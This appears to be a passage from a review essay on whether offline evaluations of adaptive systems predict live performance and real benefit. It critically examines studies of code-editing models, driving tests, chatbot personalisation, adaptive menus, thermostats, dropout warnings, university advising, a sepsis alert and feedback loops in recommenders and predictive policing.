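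The main reason may be that the tasks differed. Benchmarks often use self-contained problems like those in programming contests, while the developers were mostly filling gaps in existing code. The votes are also imperfect evidence of quality, because developers typically chose within seven seconds and may have found errors later.

Microsoft has published a comparison of models for a single task. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, built a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. They ran full A/B tests on 20 candidates over two phases of development, and compared the results with five offline benchmarks. These are some of the rank correlations:

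| Offline score | Live measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions in replayed editing sessions | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Suggestions in replayed editing sessions | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Correct completion of missing code | Accepted characters kept for five minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |

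None of the highlighted correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Models that scored well on replayed sessions tended to have more suggestions dismissed, perhaps because they made more suggestions. The most promising benchmark was the last one, in which a language model judges each new suggestion in light of whether the user accepted or rejected an earlier one. Higher scores on this benchmark went with fewer dismissals in both phases, but the plausible range for the second-phase correlation runs from −0.92 to 0.34.

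This was a hard test for the benchmarks because each correlation is based on at most ten experiments, and most of the candidates had already passed an offline screening that removed the worst models. Live results also depended on more than the model, and a benchmark that scores only the model cannot predict those other effects. When Gong and colleagues kept the model the same but stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, dismissals fell by 22.4%.

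### Errors in the live test

Offline and live rankings may also disagree because of chance in the live test. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, simulated 10,000 comparisons of two algorithms whose true performance they knew. At one level of similarity between the algorithms, a standard A/B test picked the worse one 27.49% of the time. An offline estimate, made by applying inverse propensity weighting to a log from one of the algorithms, picked the worse one 9.05% of the time.

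This happened even though the A/B test estimated each algorithm's own performance more precisely. The error that matters for choosing between algorithms *A* and *B* is the error in the estimated difference, whose variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_A-\hat V_B)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_A)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat V_A,\hat V_B)$$

In an A/B test, the two estimates come from separate groups of users, so their covariance is zero. The offline method computes both from the same log. If that log happens to contain unusually keen users, both estimates tend to be too high, and subtracting one from the other cancels part of the error.

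The offline method benefited from known choice probabilities and from users who reacted to each item the same way whichever algorithm showed it, so the result does not justify skipping live tests. Konishi and colleagues instead use the result to improve live tests. Their method makes as few wrong choices as existing approaches with half the data.

### Open-loop and closed-loop driving tests

In driving research, an offline test is called an open-loop test. The software receives recorded sensor data and plans a path for the next few seconds, and the tester measures how far the planned path is from the one the human driver took. The recording continues unchanged, whatever the software planned. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the plan, so each plan affects the sensor data the software receives next, and other road users can react. *DriveE2E* (2025) falls between the two, because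 the car's view changes as it moves but the other traffic follows a recording.

Suppose a driving program steers the car ten centimetres too far left every second. An open-loop test puts the car back on the human driver's path before each new plan, so the test never records more than a small error. In a closed-loop test, the car is two metres off course after 20 seconds unless the program corrects itself. Open-loop tests can also be too harsh. If the human driver passed a parked van before an oncoming car arrived, a program that safely waits will get a poor score.

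*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives both as reasons why the two kinds of test give different results. It adds that recorded traffic cannot react to the car, and that closed-loop results depend on details such as the simulator's physics and how the car turns a plan into steering and braking.

*Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) cites an early warning from Codevilla and colleagues that offline results may not explain how well camera-based models drive. In a 2023 planning competition, the program with the best open-loop score did poorly in closed-loop tests. A year later, Li and colleagues showed that a simple network could match the best open-loop results on a popular dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no data about the road.

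Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, tested whether newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop scores better than the old measure, distance from the human's path. They first compared distance with closed-loop scores for seven models. The model with the smallest distance had the second-worst closed-loop score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the figures in their table give about −0.14. If distance predicted the closed-loop ranking perfectly, the correlation would be −1, because a smaller distance is meant to be better. With seven models, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

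They then looked at NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan on safety and progress:

$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}$$

*NC* measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, *DAC* whether it stays in the drivable area, and *TTC* whether it keeps a safe time gap from a possible collision. *C* measures comfort, and *EP* measures progress along the route. Because *NC* and *DAC* multiply everything else, a plan that ends in a serious crash scores zero no matter how much progress it makes. The closed-loop test was Bench2Drive, which multiplies the share of a simulated route the car completes by a penalty for each infraction.

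| Model | NAVSIM score (open-loop) | Bench2Drive score (closed-loop) |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation is 0.90, and only 3 of the 28 pairs of models are in the opposite order. Two of those pairs involve SafeDrive, which came third in the open-loop test and fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that it drives too cautiously and loses points for slowness, but their data do not fit this explanation very well. SafeDrive made more progress in the open-loop test than either of the two models that passed it in the closed-loop ranking, and the version of Bench2Drive used here mostly reports speed separately from the score.

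NAVSIM's success is encouraging, but eight models are a small sample, and a model's closed-loop score can vary by about five points between runs. The models also differed in their sensors and training data. In 2025, researchers at the self-driving company Waymo found that closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell within a single family of models, but not across families.

Some differences between driving programs cannot appear in an open-loop test, because the recording fixes how far the car gets. *WorkIng* (2026) tested two programs on simulated roadworks. Their overall closed-loop scores were almost equal, but one got further by driving aggressively while the other committed fewer infractions. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore recommends using open-loop scores only as supporting evidence. Even the closed-loop tests in these studies used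 simulators, so the programs might rank differently on real roads.

### Chatbots that remember their users

Benchmarks usually put each question to a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations, but many people use chatbots that draw on their past chats or searches. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) measured the effect of this difference in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States paste thirteen prompts into their own accounts and copy the answers into a survey. They also ran the same prompts repeatedly on the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user history.

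Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies, and on all nine the answers from real accounts were more varied than those from models without history. When asked to recommend five companies, the models without history named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in real accounts.

The other four prompts came from two benchmarks, one of knowledge and one of moral judgement. For one medical question, responses from real accounts included all four possible answers, some of which never appeared in the offline test. But Wang, Ho and Koyejo chose these questions because the models' answers to them already varied, so the four prompts cannot show how often personal history changes an answer across a whole benchmark.

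Wang, Ho and Koyejo used simulated user histories to test how personal context affects benchmark scores. They gave models 514 questions from MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, ten times, each time with a different user's past conversations or a short personal profile. The scores varied by an amount comparable to the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. The researchers conclude that personal histories could completely reorder such a ranking.

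Personal history could change how models rank, but the study doesn't show that it does. It tested two models rather than the leading models on the leaderboard. If the same history lowered every model's score by three points, the ranking would stay the same. To find out whether the ranking changes, researchers would have to give all the competing models the same set of histories. ChatGPT and Gemini may also add their own instructions to a conversation, so personal history may not explain all of the difference between real accounts and the bare models.

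The two models are small and now outdated, and newer ones may use personal history differently. The study also measured only a change in the models' behaviour. Everyone pasted in the same prompts, and nobody recorded whether the answers affected what people later bought, believed or asked.

### When rankings have held

Much of the disagreement between these studies makes sense if an offline score equals a system's live performance plus an error. Suppose the errors of different systems are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. If one system leads another by *g* in true live performance, the chance that the offline test puts them in the right order is

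$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is one point, a lead of five points gives the right order more than 99.9% of the time. A lead of one point gives it 76% of the time, and a lead of 0.2 points only 56%, which is little better than tossing a coin.

This fits the good results for the simulated recommenders, which ranged from random guessing to an oracle, and the poor results for Microsoft's pre-screened candidates. It also helps explain why rankings held among the settings of OTTO's model and within Waymo's family of models, because similar systems tend to share errors, which cancel in a comparison. Schmitt's bound on small feedback likewise compares a lead with a possible error.

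A ranking can also fail because the errors favour particular systems. At Showmax, the log favoured algorithms unlike the one that had produced it. At OTTO, ranking systems by recall gave the wrong order for purchases per click because recall measures something else. In both cases a better offline measure put the best system first, but the researchers could confirm this only because they had live results.

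The live tests at OTTO, Microsoft and the delivery app lasted five days to three weeks, so they provide little evidence on whether a ranking would still hold after a year in which people had adapted to the winning system.

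## Does adapting to predictions improve results for people?

A system can rank first in offline evaluation and still rank first after deployment without helping anyone, because an accurate prediction does not always lead to a useful action. To learn whether acting on predictions helps, researchers have to compare a system that adapts with an otherwise identical one that does not. Few studies make this comparison cleanly. Many change several things at once, and some record only people's opinions of the system.

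Weibelzahl's *Evaluation of Adaptive Systems*, one of the broadest reviews, examined 43 published studies more than twenty years ago. The studies covered software that infers its users' goals, knowledge or preferences and changes its behaviour to suit them. Most failed to show any advantage from the user model, which is what the system infers about the person. This doesn't prove that there was no advantage, because a small study can miss a real benefit, and an average can hide one if the software helps the people it has modelled correctly and hinders the rest. Weibelzahl therefore proposed a four-layer version of the layered evaluation described earlier, to find out where an adaptation goes wrong.

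### Menus and toolbars

Menus are a favourable case for adaptation because software that correctly predicts which item a person needs next can put it within easy reach, but the results have varied. Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006), describe a 1989 experiment in which menus that reordered themselves by frequency of use slowed people down. In 1994, "split menus", which moved likely choices to the top, made people faster. Ten years later, the same design did worse than a fixed menu. The 1994 menus changed at most once a session, while the later ones could change after every click, and Gajos and colleagues suspect that these frequent changes made the menus too hard to predict.

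In the group's first experiment, 26 people edited documents in Microsoft Word with a fixed toolbar and three adaptive ones. One adaptive toolbar copied the predicted buttons to an extra toolbar and left the rest of the interface unchanged. Another moved them from pop-up menus to the main toolbar, which pushed other buttons aside. The third highlighted the predicted buttons in magenta. People were more satisfied with the copied buttons than with the fixed toolbar, but not significantly more satisfied with the moved ones, and they found the highlighting distracting. Task times varied too much to distinguish the designs. In a second experiment, eight researchers just clicked the buttons they were shown. They were significantly faster with copied buttons than with the fixed toolbar, but only marginally faster with moved ones.

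Judged by clicks saved, the moving design should have won, because it promoted only the buttons that took an extra click to reach. A developer who replayed old logs and counted the clicks saved would have chosen it, but that count would have left out the time people spend looking for a button that has moved.

*Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) reports a follow-up experiment with 23 people that used only the copying design. The experiment varied how often the extra toolbar held the right button and whether its contents followed a rule people could work out. The predictable version always showed the most recently used buttons, while the buttons in the other version changed at random.

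| | Random, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Predictable, 50% accurate | Predictable, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 196 | 176 | 199 | 177 |
| Use of the extra toolbar when it held the right button | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| "In control" (out of 7) | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| "Frustrating" (out of 7) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Higher accuracy cut the time people took by about 10%, and people used the extra toolbar more when its predictions were correct more often. Predictability made them feel more in control but had no measurable effect on speed. The researchers had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction and for how often people used the toolbar.

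In this experiment, better predictions helped people. But a correct prediction saved them work directly, and a wrong one did little harm because the usual button was still in its usual place. Few of the systems that act on patients or pupils have both advantages. The main part of the experiment also had no fixed toolbar, so it shows what improves an adaptive toolbar but not whether it works better than an ordinary one. And it took less than an hour, which is too short for people to develop the habits that would help them use a fixed layout.

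### Chatbots and assistants

Systems can also adapt to people without their knowledge. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 American adults talked for ten minutes with one of two versions of a companion chatbot. The static version followed a single instruction to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal. Before each reply, the adaptive version counted words such as pronouns and articles in the person's last five messages and adjusted its tone. Participants did not know which version they had.

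Participants rated the static version as more adaptive, at 4.14 out of 5 against 3.74. They were also more satisfied with it and found it more personal, though the difference in how personal it felt was only just significant in an experiment that tested seven outcomes. Trust, rapport and engagement did not differ significantly.

Brandt and Wang suggest that shifts in tone from one reply to the next made the chatbot seem incoherent. Their experiment did not test this directly, and the chat logs allow a simpler explanation. Averaged over the conversation, the two versions matched people's style about equally well, so there was little extra adaptation to notice. The adaptive version only kept its matching steady while the other's declined. The result therefore counts against this particular method more than against adapting to people in general.

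The more recent *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. The study tested an assistant that offers help without being asked, such as a reminder during a busy morning. Each of 34 people worked through ten described situations and rated the assistant's timing, usefulness and respect for their control. The assistant adjusted to these ratings after every round for one group, kept to average preferences for another, and alternated between the two approaches for a third. The adaptive assistant got higher average ratings than the static one on all five closing questions, including those on trust and overall satisfaction.

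Each group had only about 11 people, so Xuan and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive. Several people in the static group noticed that their ratings changed nothing, so irritation at being asked for feedback and then ignored may explain some of the gap. The same participants compared pairs of replies and preferred the personalised one 62% of the time, but the software had tailored those replies to simulated people, not to the participants. The preference is therefore evidence that the replies were better in general, not that fitting a reply to a particular person helps.

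The two studies may have had different results because people told the assistant what they wanted and could see it respond, whereas the chatbot inferred this from their pronouns without telling them. Both studies collected opinions, and neither shows that anyone got more done or felt less lonely a month later.

### Thermostats in student rooms

Heating and cooling allow a more objective measure, because a meter records the energy used. *Do occupancy-responsive learning thermostats save energy?* (Pritoni, Woolley and Modera, 2016) studied three five-storey residence halls at the University of California, Davis, each with 110 bedrooms. The thermostats used a motion sensor to detect when a room was empty, then let its temperature drift. They learned how quickly each room could return to its set temperature, which determined how far they let it drift, but they did not predict when students would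 leave.

After comparing some of the buildings before and after installation, the researchers switched the adaptive features on and off in alternate weeks for 13 months. This kept the weather, the students and the building much the same in both conditions. An engineering consultant had earlier modelled the savings with standard software:

| | Modelled saving | Measured in term time | Measured in summer |
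|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 10–25% | 0.1–9.8% | 20.7–29.0% |
| Heating | 20–50% | 5.8–7.9% | – |

Term-time savings were between a tenth and a half of what the model predicted. The sensors worked and fans rarely ran in empty rooms, but the prediction was based on the false assumption that an empty room with its fan off saves energy.

A simple heat balance shows why. Once a room is back at its normal temperature, the cooling system has had to remove all the heat that came in from outside during the absence. Less heat comes in when the room is warmer, so the saving is roughly

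$$S=K\int\big(T(t)-T_{\text{set}}\big)\,dt$$

where *T* is the room's temperature at time *t*, *T*<sub>set</sub> is the temperature the student chose, and *K* is the heat that enters per degree of difference from outdoors. The saving depends on how far the temperature drifts and for how long. A room that drifts by half a degree during a two-hour class contributes one degree-hour. One that drifts by four degrees for 12 hours contributes 48.

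In term time, temperatures in empty bedrooms drifted only a little. About 60–70% of bedrooms were occupied on average, and the empty ones were scattered among them in a pattern that *Why Occupancy-Responsive Adaptive Thermostats Do Not Always Save* (Woolley, Pritoni and colleagues, 2014) compares to a checkerboard. Occupied neighbours and air-conditioned corridors kept the empty rooms cool, so other fans did the cooling instead. Many absences were also too short for much drift, and cooling the room again took nearly as much extra energy as the thermostat had saved. In summer, when conference guests used the buildings irregularly, whole blocks of rooms stood empty together and their temperatures drifted much further.

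The consultant's model had grouped all the empty rooms into one zone, as if they were always next to each other. Several earlier field studies made a related mistake by treating a fan's running time as a measure of energy use. Some commercial thermostats calculate the savings they report in the same way. Other studies compared adapted rooms with unadapted ones next door, but heat passes between them, so adapting one room could also affect the other, much as fertiliser can wash onto a neighbouring plot. Randomising more rooms would not have solved this problem.

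The result is specific to buildings like these. A hotel that fills one floor at a time might save much more energy, while in a trial in family houses in Florida, the change in cooling energy ranged from a 4% decrease to a 6% increase. The measurements are also of energy, and give little evidence of whether students were comfortable when they came back.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

The thermostat at least acted on what it detected. A warning about a pupil does nothing until a teacher acts on it.

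Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimates how likely each pupil in grades 5 to 8 is to finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated it on data from more than 200,000 pupils between 2013 and 2021. The system sorted pupils well, as nearly 97% of those it classed as low risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it classed as high risk.

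To estimate whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk group. The high-risk label may have raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% interval runs from −2% to 12%, so the true effect could be zero. The result was no clearer when they looked only at schools that actively used the system. The comparison would also miss any benefit the system had for pupils on both sides of the cut-off.

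Earlier randomised trials of similar systems had disappointing results too. In one, with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, the system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no effect on suspensions or low grades. The schools struggled to put the system into practice. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

One likely reason is that a score does not tell a school what to do. Wisconsin recommended that schools look first at high-risk pupils but did not require it, and Perdomo and colleagues think many schools lacked the guidance or resources to turn a warning into effective help. Some invented numbers show how quickly the effect shrinks. The number of extra graduates is

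$$\text{extra graduates}=N\times d\times h\times e$$

where *N* is the number of pupils flagged, *d* the share who would otherwise drop out, *h* the share who get extra help and *e* the share of would-be dropouts for whom the help works. With 100 flagged pupils and shares of 30%, 50% and 20%, the school gains three graduates. A better model that raised the first share to 36% would add about half a graduate. Helping everyone it flagged would add three.

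Perdomo and colleagues question whether schools need individual scores at all. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within a school, test scores and other personal details are only weakly related to who graduates. They argue that sending help to pupils in the schools and districts with the worst results would do at least as much good as following the scores, for less money. They assume that the help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If a tutor does far more for pupils with particular difficulties, knowing which pupils have them could still be valuable. They also warn against applying the finding to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

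### Advising at eleven universities

Liu and colleagues contrast Wisconsin's weak result with a success in higher education. A randomised trial, Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), raised the six-year graduation rate at Georgia State University from 61% to 68%. At first sight, this suggests that alerts work if people act on them.

Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* reports less encouraging results from the full trial, which covered 11 American universities and more than 10,000 students who were from low-income families or were the first in their family to attend college. After six years, 70% of the students assigned to the programme had graduated, the same share as among the other students. The sample was large enough to rule out an average gain of more than about two percentage points.

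Only Georgia State had a significant gain in graduation. With 964 students there, the plausible range for the gain is roughly 1 to 13 percentage points. If the programme had no effect anywhere, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme among 11 universities about 18% of the time. The gain is probably at least partly real, though, because Georgia State developed the programme and was the only university to continue it beyond the third year, which made it the most likely place for an effect. Nearly all the gain came from Black students, whose graduation rate was 70% with the programme and 55% without it. Black students in the programme also had somewhat more contact with their advisers than other participants did.

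Even a real gain at Georgia State would not show that prediction helped, because MAAPS added a good deal more than alerts:

- Each student had a dedicated adviser, who in most cases started with no more than 150 students, far fewer than usual.
- Advisers contacted students themselves instead of waiting for them to come.
- Together they planned the courses each student needed for a degree and updated the plan regularly.
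- Alerts told the adviser when a student was going off track, and the adviser then offered specific help.

In the Georgia State trial, the comparison students also got advice based on data and alerts, but less intensively, so the trial mostly tested more advising against less. To measure what the predictions contributed, a university would have to give two groups of students the same advisers and the same amount of their time, but show the advisers alerts for only one group.

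The other universities had trouble turning alerts into help for students. A few had no working alert system for the first half of the programme, and some systems left advisers to search the data themselves. At eight universities, the new adviser worked alongside an existing one, whom students often preferred. Advisers left, caseloads grew, and the pandemic disrupted the last years of the study. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) says research is still limited on how staff interpret algorithmic recommendations and when they depart from them.

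Across the 11 universities, students in the programme were no more likely to graduate, but they were more satisfied with their advising. In the 2019 survey they rated their satisfaction at 4.1, compared with 3.7 in the other group. Although only about 8% of students answered, the difference is a reason for caution about studies that rely on ratings, such as those of the chatbot and the assistant, because people can prefer a more attentive service even when it doesn't improve their results.

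### A sepsis alert with a reported fall in deaths

Some of the most hopeful evidence comes from medicine. Sepsis is a good candidate for prediction because early treatment helps, although Epic's widely used alarm missed two thirds of cases in one outside evaluation. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, evaluated a different model, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments of the University of California San Diego's health system. COMPOSER marks unusual patients as indeterminate, which reduces false alarms. Each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month, and nurses answered over half of the alerts by saying they would tell a doctor immediately.

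The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 of them before the alert began and 1,152 in the five months after.

| | Before the alert | Expected without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Got the full set of recommended early treatments | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

Boussina and colleagues report a fall in deaths of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives. That figure compares the observed death rate with the rate in the middle column, which was projected from earlier trends and patients' characteristics. The observed rate itself fell by 0.8 points, or about nine lives, and a fall of that size could easily be due to chance with this many patients. More than half of the reported benefit therefore depends on the projection that deaths would otherwise have risen. The projection may be right, since the later period ran from December to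 April and death rates can vary with the season, but the study had no comparison hospital without the alert to confirm it. The reported fall was also statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

The improvement in treatment is more convincing, because it hardly depends on the projection and occurred at both hospitals. It is also a plausible way the alert could have saved lives. Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would tell a doctor at once, although those may have been the patients who looked most ill.

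A before-and-after comparison has another weakness when the system can affect the records. The number of recorded sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. If the alert led staff to find milder cases they would once have missed, the death rate would fall even if the alert saved no lives. Recorded severity was about the same in both periods, which counts against this explanation, and winter infections could account for the rise. The study did not examine patients who triggered an alert but turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

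Other evidence on sepsis alerts is mixed, with some successes. Boussina and colleagues cite a randomised trial of another algorithm in which deaths fell, but it had only 142 patients. For medical AI in general, *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* (2024) notes that few models reach randomised trials and fewer still show a clinically meaningful benefit.

Both San Diego emergency departments began using the alert at the same time. Staggering the start could have provided more evidence at little extra cost. If one department had started six months before the other, the second would have shown what happened to deaths over the same winter without the alert.

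## How much do people change their behaviour, and what feedback loops follow?

The San Diego sepsis study ended after five months, too early to show whether nurses would later ignore the alert or rely on it too heavily. Most research on how people react to a system is also too short to show such later changes, and much of it involves no real people.

### What a system can alter

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by what a system's decisions alter. Five kinds, including the model and individual loops described for the news app, covered all the examples in the 24 papers they reviewed:

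| Loop | What the system alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the data | A voice assistant misunderstands people with foreign accents, who stop using it, so it learns even less about their speech |
| Individual | People's traits | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The recorded signs of those traits | A borrower repays a loan and gets a higher credit score |
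| Outcome | What happens to people | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default likelier |
| Model | The training records | A hiring model learns about the skills of only those applicants the company hired |

One system can produce several of these loops at once, and it may be hard to tell them apart. If a college publishes its admission rule, some applicants will study harder and become better prepared. Others will pay for test coaching that raises their scores but does little to prepare them. The college sees higher scores from both groups, although only the first is much better prepared.

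Feedback loops can reduce errors as well as make them worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a video platform with two groups of users. In one version, users left if the platform didn't recommend a particular video to them, and newcomers tended to resemble the users who remained. The group that was less interested in the video shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. In another version, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, but the error almost disappeared as the platform recorded those users' clicks.

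A test can detect a feedback loop only if it lasts long enough for the system's effects to feed back into it. Suppose a lender raises interest rates for risky applicants, the higher rates cause extra defaults over the next two years, and the lender then retrains its model on the new data. A six-month trial would record few of those defaults and none of the retrained model's decisions. Sampling loops are even harder to detect because people who have left a service produce no more data. Even a long test would miss these loops if it covered only current users.

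Feedback loops vary enormously in length. *Looking Back to the Future* (MacKenzie, 2026) describes eye-tracking software that adapts to the last second or less of a person's eye movements, and news feeds that draw on months of reading. These periods are how far back each system looks for data, and people may take longer to change. MacKenzie complains that most research on adaptive systems is vague about these periods or uses only simulated data.

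### What listeners do when they know what the algorithm tracks

Testers usually treat a "like" as evidence of what someone thinks of a song. A listener may also "like" a song to influence what the service plays next. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) calls this strategization and reports an experiment that tested whether people do it.

They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. The player chose songs at random from the same collection for everyone, so nothing a participant did affected the next song. Only the instructions differed. At the start, the researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Everyone then used the player for five minutes. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers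 told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. A third group got no such information.

In the second session, people who had heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, about 80% more than the 6.4 rated by people who had heard about listening time. The uninformed group fell roughly halfway between them. People who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than people who did not, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

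Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who were told about listening time used likes less, although their instructions never mentioned likes. They add that the promise of recommendations changed behaviour even among people who had no information about what the algorithm tracked. This reply is good for the effect of the promise but weaker for the effect of the information. If people used the information to get better recommendations, it should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations, and the study found no strong sign that it did.

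In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real platforms. One gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others ignored songs they liked so that they wouldn't get too many similar ones, and some kept several accounts for different moods. The figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the written answers and its results varied a lot between sessions.

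The experiment challenges the assumption that people's behaviour stays the same after deployment. Two services could play the same songs to people with the same tastes, and one could record almost twice as many ratings because of what its listeners believed about the algorithm. A model that scored well on one service's log might then do worse on the other's. A rise in likes after an update could even mean that listeners dislike the new recommendations and are trying to correct them. But the experiment lasted only minutes and the songs didn't change in response to what participants did, so it measured how people adapt to an algorithm but not the rest of the feedback loop. Participants were also told what the algorithm tracked, while most real users have to guess.

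People can also respond by using a service less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a user whose opinion *x* lies between −1 and 1. Each time the user reads a recommended article with position *u*, the opinion becomes

$$x_{k}=\alpha x_0+\beta x_{k-1}+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,u$$

where *x*<sub>0</sub> is the user's original opinion, and α and β are the weights on the original and the latest opinion. Take someone firmly against a policy, at −1, who keeps reading articles firmly in favour of it, at 1. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.3, the opinion settles at about −0.14, which is close to neutral. A user who gradually stops reading returns to −1, and one who cuts back only when the drift becomes too large can stay within a chosen distance of the original view. The model uses no human data, and its main conclusion depends on an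 assumption that opinions drift back once the reading stops.

### Patrols that follow the records

Predictive policing shows how a feedback loop can mislead the police even if nobody changes their behaviour. In an invented example, two districts have equal crime, but the police start with 60 records from district A and 40 from district B. Each day they send all ten patrols to the district with more records, and each patrol records one incident.

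| | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1 day | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| After 5 days | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| After 10 days | 160 | 40 | 80% |

As with the news app, the wrong model scores better on the new records. All 100 come from district A, so a model that always predicts A would score perfectly, while one that correctly treated the districts as equal would score no better than random guessing.

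*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a milder rule, in which the chance of sending an officer to a district equals that district's share of the records. It represents the records as coloured balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. The colour of the ball drawn decides where the officer goes. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

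If the two districts have equal crime rates, the police never learn this. District A's share of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the starting records. If the districts start with 60 and 40 records, A's share averages 60% in the long run and usually ends up between about 50% and 70%. If officers instead find a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, because its visits produce slightly more records, which bring more visits, and the rule doesn't correct for this.

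The proposed correction is to discard some of the records. If police go to district A 90% of the time, they should drop 90% of the incidents they find there, and only 10% of those they find in B. Let *s* be the share of patrols that go to A, and λ the chance of finding a crime on a visit. The chances of adding a record from each district are then

$$\text{A: } s\,\lambda_A\,(1-s)\qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1-s)\,\lambda_B\,s$$

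Both contain *s*(1 − *s*), so their ratio depends only on the crime rates. In the example with 60 and 40 records, ten patrols sent by this milder rule would find about six incidents in A and four in B. The police would keep 40% of the six and 60% of the four, or 2.4 from each. The method is closely related to inverse propensity weighting, and Ensign and colleagues trace it to a standard estimator for surveys in which some people are more likely to be sampled than others.

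Like other such corrections, it can't work in the first version of the example, where every patrol goes to A and the police learn nothing new about B.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction in simulations based on Oakland, California, where estimated drug use implied that about 57% of patrols should go to the first of two regions. The urn eventually allocated all patrols to that region without the correction, but the share moved towards 57% with it. They then simulated PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities were using. Its predictions fluctuated widely between runs and did not settle at the right share, but they stayed around that share when the records were filtered.

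Residents' reports of crime reduce the problem because they do not depend on where the police go. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland region a long-run share of about 60%, close to the correct 57%. This assumes that people report crime equally well everywhere, which the researchers doubt. They acknowledge that their correction might also fail if police discoveries do not match true crime rates.

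None of this measures what happened in a real police force. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided White ones. A feedback loop could have produced this pattern of predictions, but so could biased records from before the program. The urn model also leaves out any effect that patrols may have on real crime. If patrols deterred crime in A while it rose in B, the records would be even more misleading.

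### Do recommendations make people more alike?

Researchers disagree about whether recommenders widen or narrow what people buy, read and listen to. One reason is that each person's choices can become more varied while the population's choices become less varied.

Suppose four shoppers each buy eight items: seven of a personal favourite (tea, books, batteries or coffee) and one bottle of vitamins. A recommender then promotes vitamins, and each shopper switches to four of the favourite and four bottles of vitamins. Each shopper's purchases are now more evenly spread, but vitamins have gone from 4 of the group's 32 purchases to 16.

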